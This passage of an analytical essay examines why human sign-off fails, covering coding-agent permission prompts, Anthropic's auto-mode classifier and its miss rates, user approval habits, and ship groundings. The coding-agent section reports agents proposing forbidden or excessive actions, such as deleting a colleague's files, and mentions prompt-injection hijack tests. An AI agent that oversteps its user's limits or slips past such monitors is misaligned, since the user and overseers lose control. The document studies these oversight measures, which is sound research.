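Defenders of human review can argue that the law already requires more than a click. The Amsterdam court examined what Uber's two reviewers had contributed instead of accepting their presence as enough. Such scrutiny constrains ritual approval, but it is slow and narrow. The ruling on dismissals covered four drivers and reversed a judgment from two years earlier, and the AP's fine came four years after the period it covered. A company with a nominal reviewer could go unchallenged for years. It could also respond to the ruling by interviewing every driver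 for five minutes and changing nothing else.

People can supply facts the software lacks. A courier can explain that they missed three shifts because they were in hospital, which a score cannot show. Review after a complaint focuses the reviewer on cases where somebody has a reason to think the software is wrong, much as grocery planners did best when they knew about a local event. But it depends on people complaining. PPC Land cites an AP survey in which almost 40% of people in the Netherlands did not know they could demand a human review, and a rider may also hesitate to challenge the company that assigns their shifts.

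Some of the newer rules are close to what Green proposes. The Garante ordered Foodinho to test its algorithms' results regularly, and the Platform Work Directive requires periodic evaluations. Neither check depends on one reviewer noticing one bad decision. But neither the directive nor Article 22 sets a minimum for how many wrong decisions reviewers must catch. A platform could measure how many they catch by having a second team investigate a random sample of flagged drivers from scratch, without seeing the first team's decisions. Comparing the two teams' decisions would show how many drivers the first team should have cleared and how many it did.

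## Coding agents: what people do with permission prompts and proposed plans

Developers who use a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and changes software, approve nearly every action it proposes. They usually do so on their own projects, so they have a personal reason to check, unlike a manager who approves a bad roster that loses a courier income. The makers of these agents can count approvals, and in 2026 Anthropic also measured how often people stop a dangerous action.

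### From single prompts to standing permission

Suppose a developer at the garden pump factory asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix the program that prints delivery dates. The agent reads the program's files, edits two of them, runs some tests and deletes old printouts. The settings described in Anthropic's *Permission modes* determine how many of these actions need approval.

| Setting | What the developer approves | What happens without a prompt |
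|---|---|---|
| Manual | Most edits, commands and network access, one at a time | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Most other commands | Edits, moves and deletions inside the project folder |
| Plan | A written plan, before the agent edits anything | Depends on how the developer approves the plan |
| Auto | Very little | Whatever a second AI model, the classifier, lets through |
| Bypass | Almost nothing | Almost everything |

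Developers can also write standing rules that allow or forbid a whole class of actions. A rule might allow only the factory's test command, or it might allow any command that begins with "python". The broader rule comes close to allowing every command, because a Python program can do almost anything.

When the agent presents a plan, the first option listed is to approve it and switch to auto mode, so the plan may be the last thing a person approves before the agent changes the files. The developer can also approve the plan but check each edit, or refuse it and explain what to change. Developers can approve a plan by accident, because the keys that normally switch between settings approve the plan if it is on the screen.

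*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of the 21 agent products it examined asked people to approve individual actions as of April 2026.

### People reject plans far more often than prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, so refusals had fallen from 7% to 3%. Anthropic does not explain the fall. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may propose fewer bad actions.

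Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June, 49.5% of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule allowing some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow a whole programming language. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one if these are percentages of all users, but only about half did if they are percentages of the rule-writers. 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The approval rate excludes the actions these users let through without a prompt.

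Users reject 39% of plans, 13 times the rate for single permission prompts. One likely reason is that a plan shows the faults developers care about most. Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers why they interrupt their agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned risky commands. A developer can see from a plan, but not from a prompt to edit one file, that the agent is going to rewrite the whole printing program when only the date is wrong.

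Developers also get plans one at a time, in ordinary language, and before the agent has done any work they would have to undo. Shore planners have the same advantage over ships' officers.

The 39% doesn't show how many bad plans users catch, because refusing a plan is also the normal way to ask for a revision. A developer who only wants the tests written first will choose "No, keep planning". People who ask for a plan may also have larger tasks and expect to discuss them. Anthropic reports no test in which somebody planted a flaw in a plan to see whether users would catch it.

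### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic tested how people respond to single permission prompts by hiring 1,053 testers, through a research vendor, for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

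The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only the testers or only the classifier stopped a command.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only six of those, about 5%. If the two checks had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have stopped about 16. Adding a human check behind the classifier would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped only from 937 to 943, perhaps because some commands that got past the classifier also looked harmless to the testers.

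Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused. In a separate set of 10,000 real actions by agents that its employees were using, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

### How far the result carries over to real work

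With so many testers, the group's true detection rate probably lies between 12% and 16%, so chance is a minor concern. The setting matters more. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. It is unclear from the study which effect was larger. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the product that contains the classifier.

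Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the result could mean that about one tester in seven always reads the prompts, or that every tester reads about one prompt in seven. A company could find careful reviewers and give them the important decisions only if the first explanation is true.

The fall from 17% to 5% may reflect fatigue, or it may reflect different people being in the long sessions. Suppose half of the testers work slowly and stop 29% of dangerous commands, while the other half click quickly and stop 5%. Early in a session, they stop 17% overall. If only the fast half get past 50 prompts, the later figure is 5%, even though nobody has become less attentive. Comparing the early and late rates of only those testers who got past 50 prompts would separate the two explanations, but Anthropic doesn't report that comparison.

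Surveys of working developers suggest that careless approval also happens outside test environments. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts.

| Statement about permission prompts | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| I read them carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
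| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| I check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

One interviewee said that checking every request defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". The answers are self-reported, and some people probably overestimate how careful they are. Nearly half say they read prompts carefully, but only about one tester in seven stopped a clearly dangerous command.

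In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code afterwards does not make up for failing to review the action, because an action such as deleting a file or sending data elsewhere may leave no trace in the code.

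Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more, and the difference remained. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the survey can't show that knowing about problems or working on safety-critical systems makes developers careless.

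### People who expect something to be wrong

Detection rates are much higher when bad actions are common. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyzes about 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands under time pressure. Players caught about two-thirds of the threats. But about 34% of the commands were threats, and the players knew to look for them and had no other work to finish.

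Some players caught threats simply by refusing a lot of commands. Players caught every threat in 35.2% of plays. They caught every threat while refusing no more than one in five harmless commands in only 20.8% of plays. Players refused 45% of the agent's requests to clear out old build files, a routine chore. Seven percent of players approved every command.

The game also gives some evidence on fatigue. The author grouped plays by how many commands the player completed, so sessions in each group were of similar length. In every group, players improved over the first few commands and then missed more threats towards the end. A change in who was playing is less able to explain this decline, but players may have rushed as the clock ran out.

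In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people who do not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

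| Who decided | Prompts per person | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 18 | 59.6% |
| The participant, after a model had screened the actions | 10 | 53.9% |
| The participant's own rules, with prompts where the rule was "ask" | 10.9 on average | 39.6% |

Screening raised the share of prompts that deserved a refusal from 39% to 70%, but the participants did not become stricter. This is some evidence against the idea that people will pay attention again once software removes the routine prompts. However, eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the study is weak evidence of how a developer who sees hundreds would behave.

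The group that set its own rules did worst because participants seldom used the rules to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan did not test that explanation.

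Some of these approvals were hardly mistakes. Most participants in every group let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people might welcome it. In Anthropic's study, by contrast, the testers' command was clearly dangerous, so approving it was a mistake.

### When the prompt does not show what will happen

The danger in Anthropic's test was plain from the text, so the study measured whether people read the prompt. But reading the prompt is not always enough to spot a problem. In the browser game, the command that players missed most often, 64.7% of the time, looked routine, and the detail showing that it wasn't was on the screen just above the prompt.

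*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributes 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 of those cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some cases involved both. Prompts typically showed the command but not what it would do to the files, so reading them more carefully would not have supplied that information.

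AI approvers have the same difficulty. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a test that pairs each dangerous task with a harmless one that has the same request and command. Approvers that relied on the text blocked both alike. When they could judge by the command's actual effects, they allowed less harm and blocked fewer harmless commands.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspect diffs (lists of the lines an agent has changed) were less likely to approve actions without close review for four of seven types of action. Having something concrete to look at may encourage closer review, or careful developers may inspect more diffs.

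### Checking partway through a task

Instead of approving every action separately, people can approve actions in a few batches. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that schedules an agent's pauses to minimize the expected time for the whole task. It weighs the time a person needs to check the work and find an error against the time the agent needs to redo everything from the first wrong step.

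In one of the study's tasks, an agent fills an online shopping cart in 8 steps of 20 seconds and gets each step right 87.5% of the time, so the chance that all eight are right is 0.875⁸, or about 34%. If the second step is wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent carries out 8 steps and then repeats 7, for a total of 15. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent carries out 4 steps, repeats 3 and continues with the last 4, for a total of 11. The extra check saves 80 seconds, minus the time the check takes. If the seventh step is wrong instead, the agent carries out 10 steps either way, and the extra check only adds time.

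The experiment with 48 people showed the same pattern. Checks during the task shortened it by about 29% for early errors and about 2% for errors in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% for late errors. Overall, task time fell by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. Each check also took 38% less time because people had fewer steps to review, and 81% of participants preferred the extra checks.

The result supports asking people about the direction of the work early, as happens when an agent proposes a plan. But six of the seven tasks each person supervised contained an error, so the experiment cannot show whether people would keep checking an agent that rarely made one. The time savings also depend on being able to redo the work, such as refilling a shopping cart, which may not be possible if an agent deletes a database.

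### An automatic check by default

Anthropic responded by making human approval the exception. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the classifier in March 2026 as an option for developers who wanted to leave the agent working on a large task. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and later extended it to its other plans.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to allow something it should block. A quick first stage errs on the side of blocking. On ordinary work, it flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A second stage then reasons about the flagged actions and clears most of them, reducing the share of harmless actions blocked to about 0.4%.

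When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Under auto mode, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers, because users chose their own settings and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged.

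### Objections to replacing the person

The classifier misses more in practice than its 89% catch rate for clearly dangerous commands suggests. Anthropic's March article reports a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The classifier let 17% of them through, though with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The company wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who had been checking every action carefully. Some of the 52 cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so manual approval does sometimes work.

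Usually the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A user who tells an agent to "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes to the code) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Independent tests with vaguer instructions gave much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested auto mode on a set of software operations tasks. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 128 of these tasks to test the automatic checks in three products.

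| Product | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 8% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 93% | 10% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | 20% |

For the last column, the researchers repeated the same decisions after adding a sentence to each request that stated its limits. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old test files but doesn't say whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the check approves. When the added sentence limits deletion to the user's own files, the check blocks the same action. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule that made them forbidden. The supplier's new delivery time is a similar case, because the planner knows it but it isn't in the software.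 More capable models did not consistently help.

These tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and Claude Code's figure rests on only 24 forbidden actions, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. They do support Wang and colleagues' argument that software can't fully replace people, because only the user knows what the user wants. But Wang and colleagues also think that current prompts turn people into "OK-button machines", and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that users can contribute their knowledge more effectively in the request. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

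Outsiders have also questioned the reliance on evidence from Anthropic. Evaluators commissioned by the company tried 720 times to hijack its newest models under auto mode through instructions hidden in outside content, and failed every time. The software developer Simon Willison, who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for 2026, said he would "love to believe" that Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

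Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Auto mode also hands decisions back to the user after repeated blocks, possibly hours into a session. The testers stopped only about 5% of dangerous commands late in their sessions, but they had already answered at least 50 prompts by then. A developer in auto mode may have answered none, so they would be less tired of prompts but also less familiar with what the agent had been doing.

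## Why sign-off lost its force: the cases compared

Sign-off still worked in some of these cases and failed in different ways in the others. "Unknown" in the table means the available accounts do not give the information.

| Case | Who approved | Time available | What the approver could see | Cost of refusing | Known errors caught? | State of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annabella | Chief officer | Almost 6 hours | Container weights, a limit on the wall, no alarm | Delay in port | No, but sometimes on sister ships | Partly workable |
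| YM Efficiency | Chief officer, master | 45 minutes, 15 with the final plan | Deck-strength limits, but not lashing forces | Delay, extra crane work | No | Never workable as arranged |
| Ever Smart | Chief officer, master | Unknown | Warnings about the bay that collapsed | Delay in port | No | Empty, cause unclear |
| Pel-Air duties | Operations manager | Unknown | A fatigue score that ignored standby and sleep | A late or lost flight | Only if the score was high | Never workable for standby pilots |
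| Rest-hour records | Master | After the work | Recorded hours, often the real ones too | Questions from the company | Crews often hid them | Could never prevent the shift |
| Ward rosters, Swansea Bay | Matron | About a week | The roster and its scores | A missed deadline | 3 of 12 rosters rejected, reasons unknown | Still had some effect |
| Leave limits, Hywel Dda | Ward manager, senior nurse | Unknown | Share of staff on leave | Cancelled holidays | 20 of 48 figures outside the range | Came too late |
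| Factory orders | Planner | Until the next planning run | The order, plus knowledge of the factory | Little | Not measured | Active, value unknown |
| Grocery forecasts | Planner | Unknown | The forecast, sometimes local news | Little | Half of the changes helped | Worked with local news |
| Flight routes (experiment) | Pilot | Unknown | Weather and the computer's route | Working out another route | 6 of 10 pilots | Partly worked |
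| Uber dismissals | Two risk staff | Unknown | Fraud flags and other facts | Unknown | No evidence | Not shown to be real |
| Coding-agent prompts (test) | Tester | Up to the tester | The text of the command | Very little | 13.6% | Weak, weaker in long sessions |
| Coding-agent plans | Developer | Up to the developer | A written plan | Little | Not measured, 39% of plans rejected | Still had some effect |

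There is little direct evidence that any of these checks weakened over time. Only Anthropic's test of permission prompts measured a decline, and tiredness may not have caused it. On the YM Efficiency, at Pel-Air and in the rest-hour records, the approver never had a check that could have stopped the errors that mattered.

Where sign-off worked, approvers could usually recognize the problem from what they saw or already knew, and could change the proposal without much disruption. Crews on Annabella's sister ships noticed overweight stacks before loading, and grocery planners knew about a local event. By contrast, the Ever Smart's officers had the warnings but would have had to delay the ship to act on them. Pel-Air's manager could turn down a flight but had no measure of how the pilot had slept.

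Being able to read a command and refuse it with little to lose does not guarantee that a reviewer will catch a dangerous one. Anthropic's testers could do both, and they still approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

### Muros and Kaami: 3,000 warnings, and none

Most modern cargo ships navigate with an electronic chart system (ECDIS). An officer marks the route as a string of waypoints, and the system can check it against charted dangers nearby. People, not a computer, planned the routes of the Muros and the Kaami, two cargo ships that ran aground. The software provided one check on each route, and another officer's approval should have provided a second.

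The master of the Muros signed the plan for a voyage from Teesport to France after the ship had sailed. He looked at it again on the evening of 2 December 2016 and saw that its route was longer than the one he knew. According to MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Muros* (2017), he told the second officer to change it when she took over the watch at ten to midnight, and left the bridge about 20 minutes later. She dragged four waypoints to the west with the mouse. The new route crossed Haisborough Sand, where the water in the middle was less than five metres deep and the ship needed more than six.

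She did check the line by eye. Near another shoal, the line looked too close on the zoomed-out chart, but when she zoomed in, a more detailed chart showed it was more than a mile clear. At Haisborough Sand the line looked about as close, so she assumed the same margin and did not zoom in.

When she saved the route, the system listed more than 3,000 warnings for the whole voyage, including the risk of grounding on Haisborough Sand. She assumed most of them concerned the harbour approaches and closed the window. The ship ran aground at 02:48, less than two and a half hours after she steered onto the new route. To read the whole list in that time, she would have had under three seconds per warning, and she was also on watch. She knew how to check one leg of the route at a time, but rarely did because so many of the warnings this produced seemed trivial.

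Someone had also disabled the system's audible alarm, and the function that detects dangers ahead of the ship was off. The crew liked having no alarms. The master never saw the new route, although the ship's procedures required him to approve every plan. Eight years earlier, the CFL Performer had run aground on the same sandbank after its chief officer changed the route and the master did not check it.

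Nobody on the Kaami ran the check, so there was no flood of warnings to ignore. The ship hit a charted shoal off western Scotland on 23 March 2020, and the insurers accepted it as a total loss. MAIB's *The grounding of the general cargo vessel Kaami* (2021) reports that the master drew the route alone in port, in one and a half to two hours, while the chief officer supervised loading. The company's manual told the chief officer to plan and the master to approve, but didn't cover plans the master drew himself. The chief officer did not think it was his place to check the master's work.

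MAIB ran the automatic check afterwards and found 479 errors for the whole voyage but only 15, few enough to read, for the leg on which the ship grounded. One of the 15 was the point where the route entered shallow water just before the shoal. But the master had also left the safe-water limit at 5 metres, although the ship needed 5.4.

The chief officer still trusted the plan after a direct warning. Six minutes before the grounding, a fishing boat radioed that the Kaami was heading into shoal waters. He thought the warning referred to some islands about seven nautical miles ahead, and made the planned turn towards the shoal.

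Excessive warnings therefore partly explain what happened on the Muros, but not on the Kaami. This explanation also fits the company that paid outsiders to clear 25,000 planning messages a week, but not the Ever Smart, where the program warned about the very bay that later collapsed. Other interface faults produced no warning. Annabella's loading program converted the containers without a message, and Swansea Bay's budget light was always green. An approver can hardly notice such a fault, whereas one who faces 3,000 warnings at least knows the check has become useless. UK Hydrographic Office (2026) says both problems still occur, since wrong depth settings can make a ship's alarms sound too often or not at all.

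### Time, staff and the second approver

A late plan gives the approver little chance to check it, as on the YM Efficiency. But sign-off also lost its force when approvers had more time. Annabella's chief officer had almost six hours, and Swansea Bay's matrons had about a week. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews laboratory attempts to help people find rare items in pictures, which they miss more often than common ones. Making people wait before they could answer did not eliminate the extra misses, and neither did showing them which parts of the picture they had not looked at. Extra minutes alone may therefore do little to help a planner with 400 orders. An early plan probably helps mainly because people can still change it easily.

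More staff make a second check possible but do not ensure that anyone carries it out. The Kaami had only two navigating officers, and MAIB thought that a third would almost certainly have made it possible for someone other than the master to plan the route. The Muros had three, one of whom planned the routes. Its master still signed the original plan after sailing and never saw the revision, probably in part because he considered her competent.

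In several cases each level relied on the other. Unifeeder's planners expected the ships' crews to find their mistakes, and the YM Efficiency's master expected the chief officer to raise any problems. Suppose one careful checker catches 60% of bad plans. Two such checkers who work independently catch 84% (1 − 0.4²). If each makes less effort because the other is there, and catches only 30%, the two together catch 51% (1 − 0.7²), which is less than one careful checker catches alone.

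Evidence from outside these cases is mixed on whether adding a second person helps. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which having two people search the same picture reduced the extra misses that occur when items are rare, and another in which it did not. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that automation bias affects the decisions of teams as well as individuals. Uber's two reviewers and the hospitals' two levels of approval do not settle the question, because nobody measured what each person would have caught alone.

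### What it costs to refuse

An officer who refuses a stowage plan delays the ship, and a matron who rejects a roster that was ready early may make it late. The delay goes on record under the approver's name. If the refusal was right, no accident happens, so there is nothing to credit the approver with.

This best explains why people stay silent about problems they know about. Masters who sign false rest-hour records often know the real hours, and approvers at Hywel Dda would have had to cancel holidays to bring leave back within the limits. But it doesn't explain why the second officer on the Muros missed the sandbank. She could have moved the line again in a few minutes, and she was on board herself.

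Some people refuse even when it is difficult or loses them business. Pel-Air declined some flights and lost the work, and crews on Annabella's sister ships got their plans changed. When refusing is easy, people refuse more often, but not necessarily with better judgment. Factory planners can easily replace a proposal, and they replaced many that were sound.

Incentives and skill are hard to separate on a ship at berth. Chief officers who expect to be overruled have little reason to learn the lashing calculation, and without it they have no grounds to object.

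### Can people judge plans they no longer make?

Bainbridge argued that a person who only supervises an automatic process gradually becomes less able to take over from it. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. They also learn how a process works mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. The first people to supervise an automated plant still have the skills they learned running it by hand, but their successors never acquire them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

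The Kaami's master fits this account. He had spent the previous six years on a ship where a second officer drew the routes and he only checked them. On the Kaami he had to draw them himself, and MAIB inferred from the result that he had relied heavily on the second officer's competence. If so, his earlier approvals may have added little, without anyone noticing. Both of the Kaami's officers had taken general and model-specific courses on the electronic charts and passed an online test, but neither could use the system safely.

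However, he had been on the ship for only a month, and he found the chart display too crowded but was not confident enough to change its settings. Unfamiliar equipment could explain his mistakes just as well as lost skill. The YM Efficiency's officers had never learned the lashing check, so they could not have lost that skill. The second officer on the Muros planned routes regularly and knew the system's menus, but she still missed the sandbank.

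Bainbridge's account also covers people who override too much, a problem that theories of inattention don't address. At one automated plant, operators on the night shift would switch the process to manual unless managers were present. Bainbridge explained that people value their skill, both for its status and because it assures them that they could take over. Factory planners who rework sound proposals may have similar motives. But overriding can make performance worse. In one study that Bainbridge cites, a system performed worse with computer help because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload.

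### Errors that rarely come

Parasuraman and Manzey trace complacency to competing tasks. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. Neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The competing-tasks explanation fits Anthropic's testers, who had a coding task to finish, and the second officer on the Muros, who had to change the route while keeping watch, but it does not fit the Annabella, where paying more attention to the alarm would not have helped.

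According to research on rare targets, people also miss more errors simply because errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) summarizes the experiment that started this research. People searching pictures missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this on real work in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 breast X-rays with known cancers and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of X-rays showing cancer from the usual 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read only those 100 X-rays, half of which showed cancer, in a laboratory session.

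| | Normal work, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy X-rays flagged | 20% | 27% |

Of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed during normal work, seven were found by all six in the laboratory, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. How common cancer was wasn't the only difference between the two conditions, because the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study. But the researchers thought it unlikely that people would try harder in a study than with what they believed were real patients.

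Rarity seems to affect people's willingness to raise an alarm more than their ability to spot a problem. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. The effect did not differ significantly between professionals and novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be too high.

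If this is right, urging approvers to be stricter will stop more bad plans but also more good ones. Kunar and colleagues had untrained volunteers look for cancers in X-rays and falsely told some of them that they were missing about 40% while most people missed 20%. Those volunteers then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and were no better at telling X-rays with cancer from those without. In other experiments, volunteers signed a pledge to do their best. This reduced the extra misses when they searched for a letter among other letters, but not when they searched X-rays. Signing a pledge differs from signing a particular plan, but the result is a reason to doubt that a signature alone makes people look harder.

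Psychologists still disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to hasty answers, which people correct when they can. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame drifting attention. The difference matters for sign-off because a chance to withdraw an approval would help a hasty planner but not one whose attention had drifted.

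The theory fits the coding-agent evidence fairly well. Players of the browser game, who faced many threats, caught a far larger share than Anthropic's testers, who each faced one. But rarity cannot explain why people miss an error that is not on the screen. A cancer is visible in the X-ray, while a planner looking at an order for motors cannot see that the supplier has moved its warehouse.

Feedback may also work differently outside the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger shift when people learned after every picture whether they had been right, because they kept hearing that there was nothing to find. A ship's officer usually learns only that the cargo arrived, as two of Annabella's overweight stacks did.

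### Approval as ritual, and as a place to put the blame

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly examine an organization's controls and paperwork instead of the work itself. In his account, organizations keep checks that find nothing because a completed audit reassures outsiders even if nobody has learned whether the work is any good. Organizations also learn to produce what auditors can check.

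Both grounded ships had passed such audits. The Muros had an internal and an external audit in the year of the accident, and neither found a fault in its navigation procedures. On the Kaami, the company's auditor had covered voyage planning a month before the grounding and found no discrepancies. He had not checked the depth settings, had not trained on electronic charts, and had never sailed with them as the main means of navigation. The ship carried the required printed voyage plan, but the plan differed from the route in the system in two areas. *Maritime safety awareness bulletin issue 14*, from Australia's maritime regulator, AMSA, describes another grounding. The crew had completed forms to show that they knew the bridge equipment, but none of the officers on watch knew the safety settings.

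Power's argument also fits hospitals that report the date of an approval but not what the approver found. It explains why empty sign-off lasts, but not why a particular person misses a particular error. It also explains little about coding agents, because many developers approve prompts by habit even though no auditor will check.

A more cynical explanation, close to Green's, is that organizations want the signature so they can blame the signer. The rest-hour record is more useful for blame than for safety, because it comes too late to prevent anything. If blame were the main purpose, organizations would care far more about who signed than about what the signer caught, and several of the hospital audits fit that pattern.

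Other cases do not suggest that companies use sign-off to shift responsibility onto someone else. Yang Ming added a lashing check ashore after the YM Efficiency lost its containers, which gave its own planners more responsibility. Anthropic made automatic checks the default after measuring how little people caught, although prompts had left the responsibility with the user. The accident reports are also a poor source on blame, because under British regulations MAIB investigates to prevent accidents, not to determine liability. Organizations may well introduce sign-off to catch errors and keep it because it also settles who is responsible.

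### When it is reasonable not to look

Approvers may also skip checks because the software is good and their time is worth more elsewhere. Suppose one order in 1,000 is bad, a bad order costs €400, and a planner who checks would catch half of them. Checking then saves an average of €0.20 per order. If a check takes two minutes and the planner earns €30 an hour, it costs €1, so the planner should skip it. If a bad stowage plan is just as rare but costs €1 million, a check that catches half of them saves an average of €500 per plan, much more than half an hour of an officer's time costs.

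This explanation fits the grocery planners, whose changes helped only half the time. Evans and colleagues likewise think reluctance to report rare things is sensible in most of life, though perhaps not in cancer screening.

Reasonable trust does not explain the ship cases well. MAIB reported that stowage plans far outside the limits were not uncommon, so officers had little reason to trust them. Reasonable trust should also vary with the stakes, yet Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands. But the testers' own files were not at risk, so they may have judged correctly that a mistake would not harm them.

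### The checks that worked left few reports

Most of the detailed evidence on ships and aircraft comes from accidents, which makes sign-off look worse than it is. Suppose planners send out 10,000 plans for each of two fleets, 200 of each fleet's plans are bad, and one in 20 voyages that follow a bad plan ends in a loss.

| | Bad plans stopped | Bad plans that sail | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet whose officers catch 90% | 180 | 20 | 1 |
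| Fleet whose officers catch 10% | 20 | 180 | 9 |

An investigator would write ten reports, each about a bad plan that an officer approved. The reports would accurately describe how each check failed but leave out the 200 plans that officers stopped. Investigators learned about the bad plans caught on Annabella's sister ships only because they looked into the planners' earlier work.

MAIB and its Danish counterpart tried to correct for this in their study of electronic charts. They interviewed 155 users and observed voyages on 31 ships in 2018 to find out whether the habits seen in groundings were common elsewhere. MAIB's *Collaborative study on the application and usability of ECDIS published* reports that they were. False alarms were so frequent that most users disabled or ignored the alarms.

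This result supports the accident reports. The crew of the Muros was not unusually careless, because most crews treated alarms in much the same way. But most ships do not run aground, so ignored alarms alone cannot explain a grounding. The Muros grounding also required an unsafe change of route, a missing approval and a quiet watch in the middle of the night.

Other evidence is selective in different ways. Court cases begin with a complaint, software suppliers choose which customers to write about, and field studies of factory planners can detect too much overriding more easily than too little checking.

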